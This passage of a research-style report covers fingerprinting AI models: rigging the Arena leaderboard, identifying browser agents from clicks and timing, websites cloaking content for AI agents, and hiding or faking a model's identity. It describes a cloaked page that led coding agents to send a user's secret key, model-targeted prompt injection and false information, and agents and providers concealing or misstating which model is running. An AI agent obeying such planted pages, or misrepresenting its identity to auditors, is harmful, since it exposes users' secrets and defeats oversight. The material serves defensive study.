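### Rigging with honest votes

An attacker may be able to rig a ranking without identifying any model. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated users who send only requests that suit their favourite model and then vote honestly. Using about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models, they looked for the language in which each model did best against its rivals. Adding up to 10,000 votes on Hungarian requests moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. Some models moved after as few as 500 added votes.

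Checking individual votes won't expose these voters, because they genuinely prefer the answers they vote for. The operator could notice a sudden increase in Hungarian requests, but the method also worked when the researchers chose requests by other traits, such as involving mathematics or creativity. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar requests and giving each group equal weight.

This lowers the value of knowing the model, because an attacker can get much of the same benefit without a classifier by choosing a subject that favours one model. An attacker who doesn't recognise the models and sends requests that favour none of them should gain nothing on average. In the same simulations, users who recognised the models and voted strategically gained at most 15 to 20 places, and users who only chose the language gained at most 15.

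Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number already on the leaderboard. The Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, about three times as many as in the 2025 simulations, so an attacker today might need about three times as many. The Arena's separate rankings for coding and search have only around 100,000 votes each and would be easier to rig.

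### What has happened on the real site

All the changes in rank described so far happened in simulations. Huang and colleagues told the Arena about the problem in August 2024, and Min and colleagues did in September. Huang's paper, from January 2025, includes a statement from the Arena that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. By then the site already had protection against bots, limits on how fast users could vote, and a system for finding malicious users. It was adding logins and another CAPTCHA.

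An anonymous forum user made the most specific public claim of real rigging, and said they had manipulated Arena votes and made at least $10,000 by betting on the result. The Arena replied that a simple script would not get past its defences, and that attackers may not notice when it filters out their votes. It did not say whether it had blocked this attempt, and the claim remains unproven.

A separate dispute concerns whether the Arena's rules favour large companies. In *Our Response*, Arena denies this but says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them. If so, an attacker promoting a leading model would encounter it more often than the simulations assume.

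Betting markets give people with no connection to an AI company a reason to rig the ranking. Struct's *Will Meta have a #1 AI model this year* lists a market on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026, with $1.81 million in trades. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by the bot-detection company Castle, describes a market on the prediction site Polymarket that will pay out according to which company leads the Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. In a small informal test on the Arena, Castle found that Google's and Anthropic's models tended to structure their answers differently. Anyone can learn these differences by using the Arena, because it reveals the models' names after every vote.

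A fixed deadline also weakens defences that remove bad votes later. In June 2026, a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart while the betting site Kalshi was taking bets on whether its singer would have a number one. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but Kalshi had already paid the winners. Castle notes that there is no public proof that anyone bought the streams to win the bet, and that the simulations by Huang, Min and their colleagues do not show what rigging the Arena would cost today.

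## Browser agents: what websites can infer and what they do with it

A browser agent operates a web browser for its user and reports only to that user, so the websites it visits get little or no text of the kind that LLMmap or an Arena voter would analyse. A site's owner can still record where the agent clicks, how far it scrolls and how long it pauses. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a classifier can often identify the model from these actions if it was trained on data from the same model in the same harness. There is much less evidence about what websites do with such information. The most careful survey so far found sites that react to the name an agent gives, but its method could not have detected sites that react to the model.

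### Recording 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon

The Oxford experiment tested 14 models that can read screenshots. Nine were open models that the team ran on its own machines. The other five, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran on other companies' servers. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks once, drawn from two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia (2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES) and two sets of products to find on Amazon (WebShop and DeepShop). All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model a screenshot of the page and turns its output into clicks, scrolls and keystrokes.

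A short script in each page recorded these events to the nearest millisecond. The team inserted it through the agents' browser, without the involvement of Wikipedia or Amazon, whereas a real site owner would put it in the site's own pages. They assumed that the owner already knows the visitor is an agent, and they ignored the agent's internet address and the technical details its browser sends, which are easy to fake.

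The team calculated 41 numbers from each session. Some are counts, such as clicks or pages opened. Others describe timing, such as the delay before the first action, the average gap between clicks, and whether the agent slows down as the session goes on. The rest measure how widely the clicks spread over the screen, how often the agent scrolls back up, how much of a page it scrolls through before leaving, and how often it presses keys such as Enter instead of typing characters.

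The best of five classifiers was XGBoost, a standard program that builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The team trained it on half the tasks, used a quarter to choose its settings, and tested it on the remaining quarter.

### How well clicks and pauses identify a model

The team report their results as F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of sessions labelled as model A that really came from model A. Recall is the share of model A's sessions that the classifier found. The F1 score is

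*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose model A produced 75 of the test sessions, and the classifier labels 80 sessions as model A, 60 of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 80%, and F1 is 77%. A classifier can't get a high F1 by labeling every session as model A, because its precision would fall sharply.

The average F1 across the 14 models was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The team's headline figure of 96% is for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. In the full results, Qwen3.5-27B scored slightly higher, at 97%, on the other Wikipedia set. The lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%, and GPT-5.4 between 68% and 92%.

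Across all 14 models, the team found no significant correlation between how capable a model was and how easy it was to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the most FRAMES questions correctly, 88%, and had one of the lower F1 scores for identification on that task. But Qwen3.5-27B was the easiest to identify and answered 63% correctly, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B had an F1 score of 90% and answered under 3% correctly.

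Identification is much more accurate when there are fewer candidate models. With two, average F1 was about 97%, roughly the accuracy assumed in the first section's hypothetical market.

The classifier also needs many events to identify a model reliably. Average F1 over the four sets was 27% after the first ten events of a session, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, close to the 75% for whole sessions. Every keystroke counts as an event, so typing a short search can use up the first ten. A site would have to wait before showing an agent a page made for its model, and an agent that opens one page and leaves would probably be gone before the site could identify the model.

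Timing contributed most to the results, so the classifier may have partly recognised the computers on which the models ran. Some models ran in the team's laboratory and others on their vendors' servers. The team checked this by changing the software that served three open models. A classifier trained with one program and tested with the other still scored 83% to 84%, and one that ignored timing scored 70% to 73%, where guessing would give about 33%. The team did not vary the hardware or its location, so the same model might look different to a site when it runs in a busier data centre or on another continent.

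Adding random delays between actions sharply lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on normal sessions. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the accuracy, because the classifier then relied more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used. The team also gave four models a standard browsing procedure, with instructions such as starting with one short search and checking the results in order. F1 fell from 92% to 44%, and retraining raised it to 96%. Both defences work only until the attacker obtains sessions recorded under the same conditions and retrains on them.

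### New sites, harnesses and models

The good results depend heavily on training conditions. The table gives the classifier's average F1 on tasks, sites or harnesses missing from its training. The harness tests used only six models, so guessing would score about 17% there.

| What the classifier trained on | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| *14 models* | |
| The same set of tasks | 73–79% |
| The other set of tasks on the same site | 41–56% |
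| Both sets of tasks on the same site | 71–81% |
| Tasks on the other site | 26–30% |
| *Six models* | |
| The same harness | 80–83% |
| The other harness | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses | 74–81% |

The second harness was Browser Use, a popular open-source program that gives the model both a screenshot of the page and its code. A classifier trained on Midscene.js did no better than guessing when the same models worked through Browser Use, and vice versa. The harness determines which actions are possible and how they reach the page, so a classifier trained on one harness learns only how a model behaves in that harness. Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy.

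A site owner can meet these conditions at moderate cost. The owner needs recordings from only one site and can make them by sending agents there. The Oxford data set took about three days to collect and cost $2,890 in fees for the commercial models. A third of the sessions would have given nearly the same accuracy, and retraining the classifier takes about three seconds. Covering the harnesses is harder, because an owner can run any model inside an open-source harness but can't put 14 different models into a commercial product such as OpenAI's Atlas browser. The team tested no commercial products.

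New models are a further difficulty. To test whether the classifier could detect them, the team left one model at a time out of the training data and checked whether its sessions looked less familiar than those of the other models. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen session from the unknown model looks less familiar than a randomly chosen session from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most models scored above 0.6, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, which was very easy to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, scored 0.38 on WebShop. Its sessions there tended to look more familiar than those of models in the training data, so a site would confidently misidentify it as another model.

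### Recognising the product

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied finished products in *FP-Agent*. They built a test website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded about 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents: Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. They also recorded 56 students doing the same tasks. Their classifier used 50 measurements of behaviour and 418 details that the browser exposes, such as screen size and installed fonts.

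Behaviour alone distinguished the seven agents and the humans from one another with an average F1 of 99.9%. Browser details alone gave about 80%, because several agents ran in ordinary copies of Chromium on the same computers and looked identical.

Many of the differences come from the products' code. With every agent, the mouse pointer jumped to the spot to be clicked instead of moving across the page. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with the Windows shortcut even when its browser identified itself as running on a Mac. Skyvern inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters, which its published source code confirms.

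Such habits reveal the harness and would probably remain if the company changed the model. Wang and colleagues treat Browser Use as one thing to recognise, whatever model it runs, whereas the Oxford team ran six models inside it and could usually tell them apart. Recognising a product can still narrow down the model. Claude for Chrome, for example, presumably runs one of Anthropic's. A site could first identify the harness and then identify the model with a classifier trained on that harness, though neither team tried this.

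FP-Agent has some of the same weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on, its F1 score using behaviour alone fell to 63–80%. Adding the browser details brought it back to 93–97%, but those details partly reflect the few computers in the study. FP-Agent also can't recognise a new product until someone adds it. But it is faster than the Oxford classifier. With both kinds of evidence, its accuracy levelled off after about a minute.

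### Pages that only one model would see

Researchers worry that a site could use what it infers about a visitor to decide what to show. Serving different content to different visitors at the same address is called cloaking. Sites first used it to deceive search engines, by giving their crawlers a page full of popular search terms and giving people something else.

*A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) applied the idea to AI agents. In a small test, a website showed human visitors normal technical documentation. When it detected an agent, it showed a page that required a secret key stored on the user's computer to view the documentation. The test used the programming tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three models sent the key. The agent then received the documentation, so the user would have noticed nothing.

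This attack requires telling agents apart from humans, which is easier than telling one model from another. It also gives no reason to identify the model, since the same page worked on all three. Three models and one page are too few to generalise from, but prompt-injection competitions have measured on a far larger scale how well one text works across models.

*AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists six classes of content designed to exploit visiting agents, with cloaking in the first. It relies on Zychlinski's paper for evidence that websites can do this, so it adds no independent test. Franklin and colleagues also warn that if rules required agents to disclose their identity when they open a page, as some people propose for accountability, a malicious site would no longer need a classifier to choose its trap.

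Lugoloobi and colleagues at Oxford also describe attacks that a site could aim at one particular model, though they did not build any of them. The site might serve a prompt injection known to work on that model, or a confusing page that makes an expensive model reason at length, which costs the user money. It might also give false information to one model and accurate information to everyone else. A researcher checking the site with a different model, a security company's crawler, or a user who opened the page to check the agent's report would then find nothing wrong with it.

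The classifiers' error rates suggest that such a page would be hard to keep secret. In the F1 example above, the classifier labelled 80 sessions as model A, but 20 of them came from other models. A site that trusted the label would also show its trap to those 20 visitors, one of whom could be an auditor. If model A rarely visited the site, false detections would make up a larger share of all detections, as on the Arena. A site that acted only on confident guesses would miss many of its intended targets. An auditor can also visit with several models, although each would have to browse long enough and use a common enough harness to trigger the trap.

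### Comparing what agents and browsers receive

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how popular websites respond to different visiting software. Each request for a web page includes a line called the User-Agent, which names the software making the request. For example, ChatGPT uses the name ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page for someone, and OpenAI collects training data under the name GPTBot. Anyone can write any name in this line, so the researchers could request the same page under different names and compare the results.

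Comparing a page fetched as Chrome with the same page fetched as an AI agent has two problems. The first is that sites react to more than the name a visitor gives. The blog API Evangelist (2026) found this when testing how Time magazine's website treated AI visitors. Its first requests, sent with a common download tool, suggested that Time blocked three of the AI names, but requests using the same names from a different program received pages with advertisements. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by sending every request from the same software and internet address and changing only the name.

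The second problem is that web pages change. Headlines rotate, and two Chrome users may see different text a minute apart. The team requested each page 18 times within a minute or two. They made the first and last requests as Chrome. In between, they made 15 requests under other names in random order, plus a third Chrome request at a random point.

To compare two copies of a page, they calculated a difference *d* between 0 and 1, which is one minus the share of short word sequences that the copies have in common. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the first and last Chrome copies and *A* is the copy sent to the agent, the change due to the name is

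Δ = min(*d*(*B*₁, *A*), *d*(*B*₂, *A*)) − *d*(*B*₁, *B*₂)

Suppose the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10 because of rotating headlines, and the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12. Then Δ is 0.02, below the study's threshold of 0.05, so the page counts as unchanged. A second measure counts words in the agent's copy that appear in neither Chrome copy, again after subtracting the page's normal variation. It catches a short message added to a long page.

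The third Chrome request shows how often the method gives a false alarm. A site that ignores names should treat this request like all the others, so any difference the method finds there must be chance. The team set the thresholds on half of the sites so that the method would flag no more than 1% by chance, and it flagged 0.9% of the other half. A plain text comparison without this calibration would have flagged 7.2% of sites for the extra Chrome request and 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI names, so nearly all of its findings would have been noise. The calibrated method found 97% of the changes that the researchers planted on test pages.

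### One refusal in five

The main test covered 4,705 sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026. The other domains were duplicates or did not return a usable page to Chrome. The table shows how often sites refused a visitor, or sent it different text, when Chrome got the normal page.

| Name given in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the text |
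|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra request) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |

About a fifth of sites refused a visitor that called itself an AI agent. Sites refused a fake Googlebot just as often, so most of these refusals don't target AI in particular. A few companies that deliver and protect web pages make many of these decisions. Cloudflare and Akamai serve 49% of the sites in the test and accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai often refused even an unknown bot. Sites behind Cloudflare almost never did, but 27% of them refused ChatGPT-User, which suggests a rule written for AI names.

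Many of these sites probably refused the requests because they came from an imitation. The researchers used Claude's web tool to request 180 pages that had refused their own imitation of Claude-User. The real tool, which connects from addresses that Anthropic publishes, retrieved 77% of them. Sites blocked only 2%, and the tool declined to fetch another 14%, for reasons such as a site's published request that crawlers stay away. At least in Anthropic's case, a large company's real agent is therefore refused far less often than the table suggests. An independent developer's agent, with no published addresses to prove its identity, would be refused more often.

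Altered text was much rarer, at 3% to 5% of sites for the AI names and 2.9% for the unknown bot. Most of the changes were unrelated to AI. For example, some sites send any unfamiliar program a shorter page, and some that normally build pages in the visitor's browser send known crawlers a finished version.

Even an innocent change to a page can affect what the user learns. Chen and colleagues had six open models summarise the pages and answer questions about them, once from the agent's copy and once from Chrome's. When the agent's copy was missing text, the two sets of answers differed in substance 61 to 78 percentage points more often than answers from two Chrome copies did, depending on the model.

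### Text written for AI systems

The researchers then looked for text that sites addressed to AI systems and did not send to browsers. An automatic filter flagged 177 sites, mostly for block notices and requests to sign in. After the team checked these by hand, four sites remained. Two sent documentation written for programming agents, and one sent an introduction for AI readers of its documentation.

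The fourth was a major news publisher. On all three pages the team sampled, it answered every request that used an AI name with a version containing a bank's sponsored text. Browsers and Googlebot got the page without that text. The finding matches press reports from the summer of 2026 about Time, which had begun selling what it calls agent ads. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* adds that The Register independently reproduced the result, and that Time began converting its pages for AI systems in June with the advertising company Mobian.

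According to Digiday, advertisers such as Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute hope that AI systems will repeat information from the ads in their answers. It is not yet clear whether this works. The ads carry a disclosure, but Fast Company Middle East points out that a chatbot may include the advertiser's claims in its answer and leave the disclosure out. The publication also describes Oasy, a company that inserts advertisers' messages written specifically for bots.

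Sites more often address AI systems openly. Of 6,648 domains that returned a page, 17% publish llms.txt, a public file that describes the site for language models. On about 70 sites, the file includes instructions on how to describe the site, which pages to trust over other sources, or which of the site's products to recommend. Chen and colleagues tested 66 of these instructions on the six open models. Answers agreed with the instruction 50% of the time when it was removed and 57% when it was present. The share rose for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points. A site can thus slightly influence all six models with one public text, without knowing which model is reading it.

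### What the survey could not catch

All the differences in the survey follow from the name the visitor declared. ChatGPT-User names a product's page fetcher and stays the same whichever OpenAI model is running. Time's site sent the same kind of page to every AI name. Neither case involves a site inferring the model, which is the first step in the attacks the Oxford team fear.

The survey could not have found such a site. Its programs loaded pages and left without clicking, scrolling or typing, so a classifier like the Oxford one would have had nothing to analyse. Chen and colleagues say future studies should look at searches, forms and checkouts. Their method also compares only text, so it would miss a change to an image or a price that doesn't alter the extracted text, and either could matter a good deal to a shopping agent. It found only 42% of the smallest planted deletions. Apart from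 the test with Claude's tool, it could not detect pages that a site reserves for agents with a verified identity.

Websites that treat agents differently by name also miss many browser agents. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* reports that a website cannot distinguish the agent in OpenAI's Atlas from a person using Chrome, and that Atlas retrieved a subscribers-only article from MIT Technology Review. Wang and colleagues show that sites can detect browser agents by examining their behaviour, but the common defences don't yet do this. When the researchers switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The tools stopped only Manus, which Cloudflare lists in its directory of known bots.

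## Can a deployer hide the model, or fake it?

A deployer might try to stop tailored attacks by concealing which model it runs, but many products have already disclosed it. Chat and coding tools often let users pick a model by name from a menu, and other products name it in their documentation. Some companies also publish lists of the suppliers that handle their customers' data, which can reveal the AI vendor if not the exact model. Even a company that doesn't disclose its model may reveal it by accident.

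### A coding model's hidden origin

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own achievement. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement didn't mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Within hours, a developer inspected the tool's network traffic and found a model identifier containing "kimi". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and quickly blocked it again, but by then it had to confirm the finding. A co-founder called the omission a mistake.

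In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor now names the base model openly, for instance in Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*.

The name had leaked from the software around the model, so the developer didn't need fingerprinting. But knowing the name only partly helps an attacker. Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. An attacker can download Kimi K2.5 and search it for weaknesses, but Cursor's training may have removed some of them and added others.

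Some providers do keep a model's origin secret for a while. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes Ox Alpha, a free model that appeared on the OpenRouter model marketplace in August 2026. Its provider stayed anonymous and stored every prompt that users sent.

### Rewriting every answer

The LLMmap paper found that replacing only the most revealing answers fails once the attacker asks other questions. *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (Kurian, Holland and Oesch, 2025) tested a broader defence, in which a second language model rewords every answer before the user sees it.

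The experiment used nine small open models. Without the defence, LLMmap identified each of them correctly in at least 18 of 20 attempts. With the defence, a model chosen at random each time from the other eight rewrote the answers. The experiment tested seven instructions for this rewriter. The best cut LLMmap's average accuracy to 24.4%, and the worst cut it to 47.4%. Accuracy also varied by model, from 5% to 45%. Under the best instruction, LLMmap named the rewriter instead in 17.2% of cases, so the answers had partly taken on the rewriter's style.

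To check that the meaning survived, Kurian and colleagues used an embedding model to compare the texts before and after rewriting. A score of 1 means the embedding model detects no difference in meaning. The instruction that hid the model best averaged 0.956, and the other six scored between 0.944 and 0.968. Better concealment did not require changing the text more, since the instruction with the lowest similarity score was only middling at hiding the model. However, the score can miss small changes that matter. A rewritten hotel description with one wrong digit in the price would still score close to 1. Rewriting also means that the operator pays for a second model to process every answer and the customer waits longer.

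The classifier in this test was trained only on unaltered answers. When the Oxford team added random delays to browsing, they recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining on delayed sessions, and an attacker could try the same with rewritten answers. The attacker would first have to guess which model does the rewriting and with what instructions, so the defence would still add some work.

Kurian and colleagues also improved the attack. They had a language model write 50 questions and trained a program, by trial and error, to choose the most informative ones. The program chose three, which correctly identified which of the nine models was running in 93.9% of 180 tests. Three questions drawn at random from the same 50 reached 82.2%. The models ran with different randomness settings but not different system prompts, which makes the task easier than LLMmap's original one. An attacker who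 needs only three questions is still harder to notice than one who needs eight.

### Passing as a stronger model

Disguising the model as another one could protect a deployer better than hiding it. In the first section's invented market, where two models are equally common, an attacker who can't identify the model succeeds 22.5% of the time, but one who is sure it's the other model uses the wrong input and succeeds only 5% of the time.

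*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies disguise as a way to cheat customers. In its scenario, a provider charges for a strong model but runs a weaker, cheaper one that it has trained to imitate the strong model's answers to the kinds of questions customers use to check which model they are getting. The paper calls this method GhostPrint.

A small model can't imitate a large one on every possible question, but a check covers only a limited range of them. The team analysed this mathematically for a single layer of each model. Let *R* be the difference between the strong layer and the weak one, and let *r* be the number of independent directions in which a cheap round of training can correct the weak layer. The numbers λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure how much the checking questions vary along each direction. With the best correction, the average squared error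 satisfies

error ≤ ‖*R*‖² · (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …)

If the questions are very similar, nearly all their variation lies in the first few directions. The sum on the right is then close to zero, and the imitation can be almost perfect on those questions but poor on others. A full model has many layers that interact in more complicated ways, so the formula makes the attack plausible but can't be used to predict how often it will work.

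The experiments used three pairs of 2024 models, one pair each from the Gemma, Qwen2 and Phi-3 families. In each pair, the smaller model imitated the larger one. Zhang and colleagues tried three identification tests: LLMmap; a classifier trained to distinguish two models by their answers to ordinary chat requests; and a statistical test of whether a batch of answers could have come from the genuine model. The table shows how often each test accepted a model as the larger one. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which a small Gemma model imitated a larger Qwen2 model, and a small Qwen2 model imitated a larger Gemma model.

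| Test | Weak model, untrained | Weak model, trained | Genuine strong model | Trained to imitate another family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% | 0–6% |
| Two-model classifier | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% | 95–97% |
| Statistical test | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% | 7–33% |

LLMmap accepted the trained Gemma model in 95% of tests, slightly more often than the real one. The statistical test was harder to fool, probably because it compares the whole spread of answers, whereas a classifier only picks the closest known model.

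A customer can catch more fakes by combining tests. When Zhang and colleagues trained their models to pass all three tests, the statistical test still accepted the fake Gemma only 17% of the time, the fake Qwen2 27% and the fake Phi-3 53%. A customer who required a model to pass all three would accept each fake no more often than that, but would sometimes reject the genuine model.

The training also copied the strong model's style without its ability. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the disguised Gemma model solved 9%, while the model it imitated solved 50%. A customer could expose this fake by giving it problems that the real model can usually solve. The fake Phi-3 would be harder to catch this way, because it solved 78% and the real one solved 86%.

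These results are less encouraging for a deployer who wants to mislead attackers. The disguise worked against LLMmap only within a family, and an input that manipulates the larger Gemma may well manipulate the smaller one too, though the experiments did not measure this. Disguising a Gemma model as a Qwen2 should protect it better, but that disguise almost never worked. The method also requires training the model. A deployer can do this with an open model, but usually can't train a rented one to this extent. Rewriting can be used with either, but it is a poor disguise. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make the weak models pass as the strong ones with Kurian's rewriting, it worked against LLMmap in 20%, 40% and 0% of tests.

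### What the serving software reveals

A model's answers also contain traces of the programs and chips that produced them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) showed that an outsider can identify those programs and chips from the text alone.

The traces come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and each combination of software and chip has its own order. These small differences can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In one example, the same model gave "yes" a probability of 38%, 50% or 56% in reply to a factual question, depending on the system it ran on.

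The team ran three small open models on 30 combinations of serving program, chip and attention software, which carries out a central step of the computation. They chose prompts likely to make several next words almost equally probable, and trained classifiers on the answers. When the models always picked the most probable word, the classifiers identified all three parts of the system perfectly, with as few as 113 prompts. When the models picked words with some randomness, average accuracy was 76% to 80% for the serving program (random guessing would score 25%), 58% to 78% for the chip (33%) and 46% to 71% for the attention software (17%). The results with randomness took 50 answers to each prompt, or several thousand queries, which an operator could easily notice.

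An attacker would use this method to look for known security flaws in the serving program. These are ordinary software bugs, like the one in Solaris, and are unrelated to the model's preferences. The method works only if the attacker already knows the model and its system prompt, and can run the same model on every candidate system for comparison. It therefore can't be used on proprietary models, and a deployer who hides the model also largely hides the serving software. Making the answers more random would also help the deployer, but some products need the same answer every time. Wimbauer and colleagues note that customers could also use the method to check that they are getting the hardware they were promised.

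### Customers and regulators who want the name

Some services that resell access to well-known models appear to secretly serve different ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) fingerprinted such services. One advertised GPT-5 at the official price, but its answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model that costs far less to run. Another charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o mini, but its answers matched a Qwen model. Fingerprints can be wrong, but buyers would have had little reason to suspect a substitution without them.

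Governments have also taken an interest in which model a product uses. In September 2026, AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026) reported that the search tool on the Federal Register's website ran on Alibaba's Qwen, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of maliciously copying Anthropic's technology. The same month, *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) relayed a report that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude. If they had, users were talking to another company's model and sending that company their data.

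A regulator may need to know more than the model's name, since a model that is safe with one system prompt can be harmful with another. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan et al., 2026) aims to identify the exact configuration, so that a regulator could reuse the results of an earlier audit. LLMmap is poorly suited to this because it was designed to ignore such differences. It usually misidentifies a model altered to stop refusing requests as the original.

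FLIPS prompts a model for random sequences of two symbols. Models are bad at producing randomness, and each configuration has its own biases, which a classifier can learn from 57 statistics about the sequences. Richardeau and colleagues tested FLIPS on 237 configurations of 25 open models, with different system prompts, randomness settings and degrees of compression. From 32 answers, it identified the right configuration 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for an adapted version of LLMmap.

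FLIPS did much worse with configurations missing from its database. When these made up a tenth of the total, it detected 41% of them, and only 23% of its warnings were correct, so a regulator would have to investigate more than three false alarms for each correct warning. Richardeau and colleagues also assume an honest provider. A dishonest one could watch for unusual requests and answer them with the model it had shown the regulator.

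Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version of that trick. A filter sent anything resembling a known LLMmap question to the strong model and everything else to the weak one. LLMmap accepted the result in 35% to 70% of tests. The trick did not help against the classifier that uses ordinary chat requests, because the filter could not distinguish them from customers' requests.

### Tracing the model behind an attack

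Companies under attack from AI agents also want to know which models the attackers use. Like Cursor, attackers sometimes reveal this by mistake. The security team Unit 42 identified DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent in one campaign because the attacker left logs and configuration files exposed. The decoy servers in *Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, are meant for the more common case, where the defender sees only what the agent does to the server.

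The researchers' roughly 90% accuracy on 15 models comes mostly from agents giving their own names. Those names alone identified the right model in 84% to 90% of runs, and the agents' writing alone in only 36% to 54%. But agents also give false names. One agent running Grok 4.6 named itself 123 times, using 69 different strings, and gave its exact name only once. The researchers' program therefore takes the first plausible name that isn't on a list of names that agents often give falsely. This was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for taking the first name the agent gave.

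In a separate comparison, agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs when it was required as a routine part of connecting. When the request came through a prompt injection, they gave it in none of 30 runs and recognised the injection as an attempt to manipulate them.

Another decoy identified the harness without asking the agent anything. It recorded behaviour that the harness controls, such as how it masks passwords before the model reads them and how long it waits for a slow command. It named the right one of four possible harnesses in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs, the evidence ruled out all but one harness, and the answer was always correct. In most of the others, the evidence only favoured one harness, because the model could have caused the same behaviour.

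Pasquini and colleagues then told six of the models to conceal their identity and give a particular false name. The agents used the false name in 92% of runs. Accuracy based on declared names fell from 95% to 8%, and the combined method's accuracy fell just as far because it accepts any plausible name. Accuracy based on writing barely changed, from 81% to 77%. These writing scores are higher than those in the main test, probably because this test used a single task and the classifier had been trained on every model, harness and task in it.

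The researchers propose accepting the name an agent gives only if they have writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from the agent's writing. This raised accuracy on agents that gave false names from 8% to 79%. But all three false names belonged to models outside the set of 15. The rule would fail if an attacker told the agent to give the name of another model in the set, unless the program also checked that the writing matched the name.

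The test also suggests that a deployer would gain little from the easiest way to hide the model, a line in the system prompt telling it not to identify itself. The instruction usually works, but an observer can still recognise the model from its writing.

### Whether hiding the model is worthwhile

One argument for concealment is that it makes attacks harder. Kurian and colleagues point out that attackers already had an accurate identification tool when deployers had no good defence against it. Their defence, which rewrites the model's answers, would defeat someone who downloads LLMmap and runs it unchanged. A more determined attacker would have to collect rewritten answers from many models and train a new classifier, and some would choose an easier target.

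The opposing view draws on Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Zhang and colleagues apply it to identification tests, arguing that a credible audit can't depend on keeping its method secret. The principle also counts against relying on hiding the model's identity. The model's name would make a poor key because there are only a few dozen likely values, switching models is expensive, and employees and suppliers know the name.

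Hiding the model, even perfectly, helps little when the attacker gets many tries or one model dominates the market. It also leaves all of the model's weaknesses in place, so a deployer that relies on secrecy loses its protection as soon as the model's name leaks.

Concealment also makes an honest provider look dishonest. A customer who used LLMmap to check a service that rewrites its answers would fail to confirm the advertised model about three times in four. The provider could tell customers and regulators the model's name in confidence, but that doesn't help a customer who suspects the provider of lying. That customer needs a test that works without the provider's help, and an attacker can run the same test. The provider could turn off the rewriting for auditors' accounts, but a dishonest provider could use the same switch to give auditors the advertised model and everyone else a cheaper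 one.

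## Do LLM judges favour their own model's writing?

An attacker who knows which model scores or ranks a set of texts can have the same model write an entry. This takes no technical skill, but identifying the judge only helps if it favours its own writing over that of other good models.

### Where models act as judges

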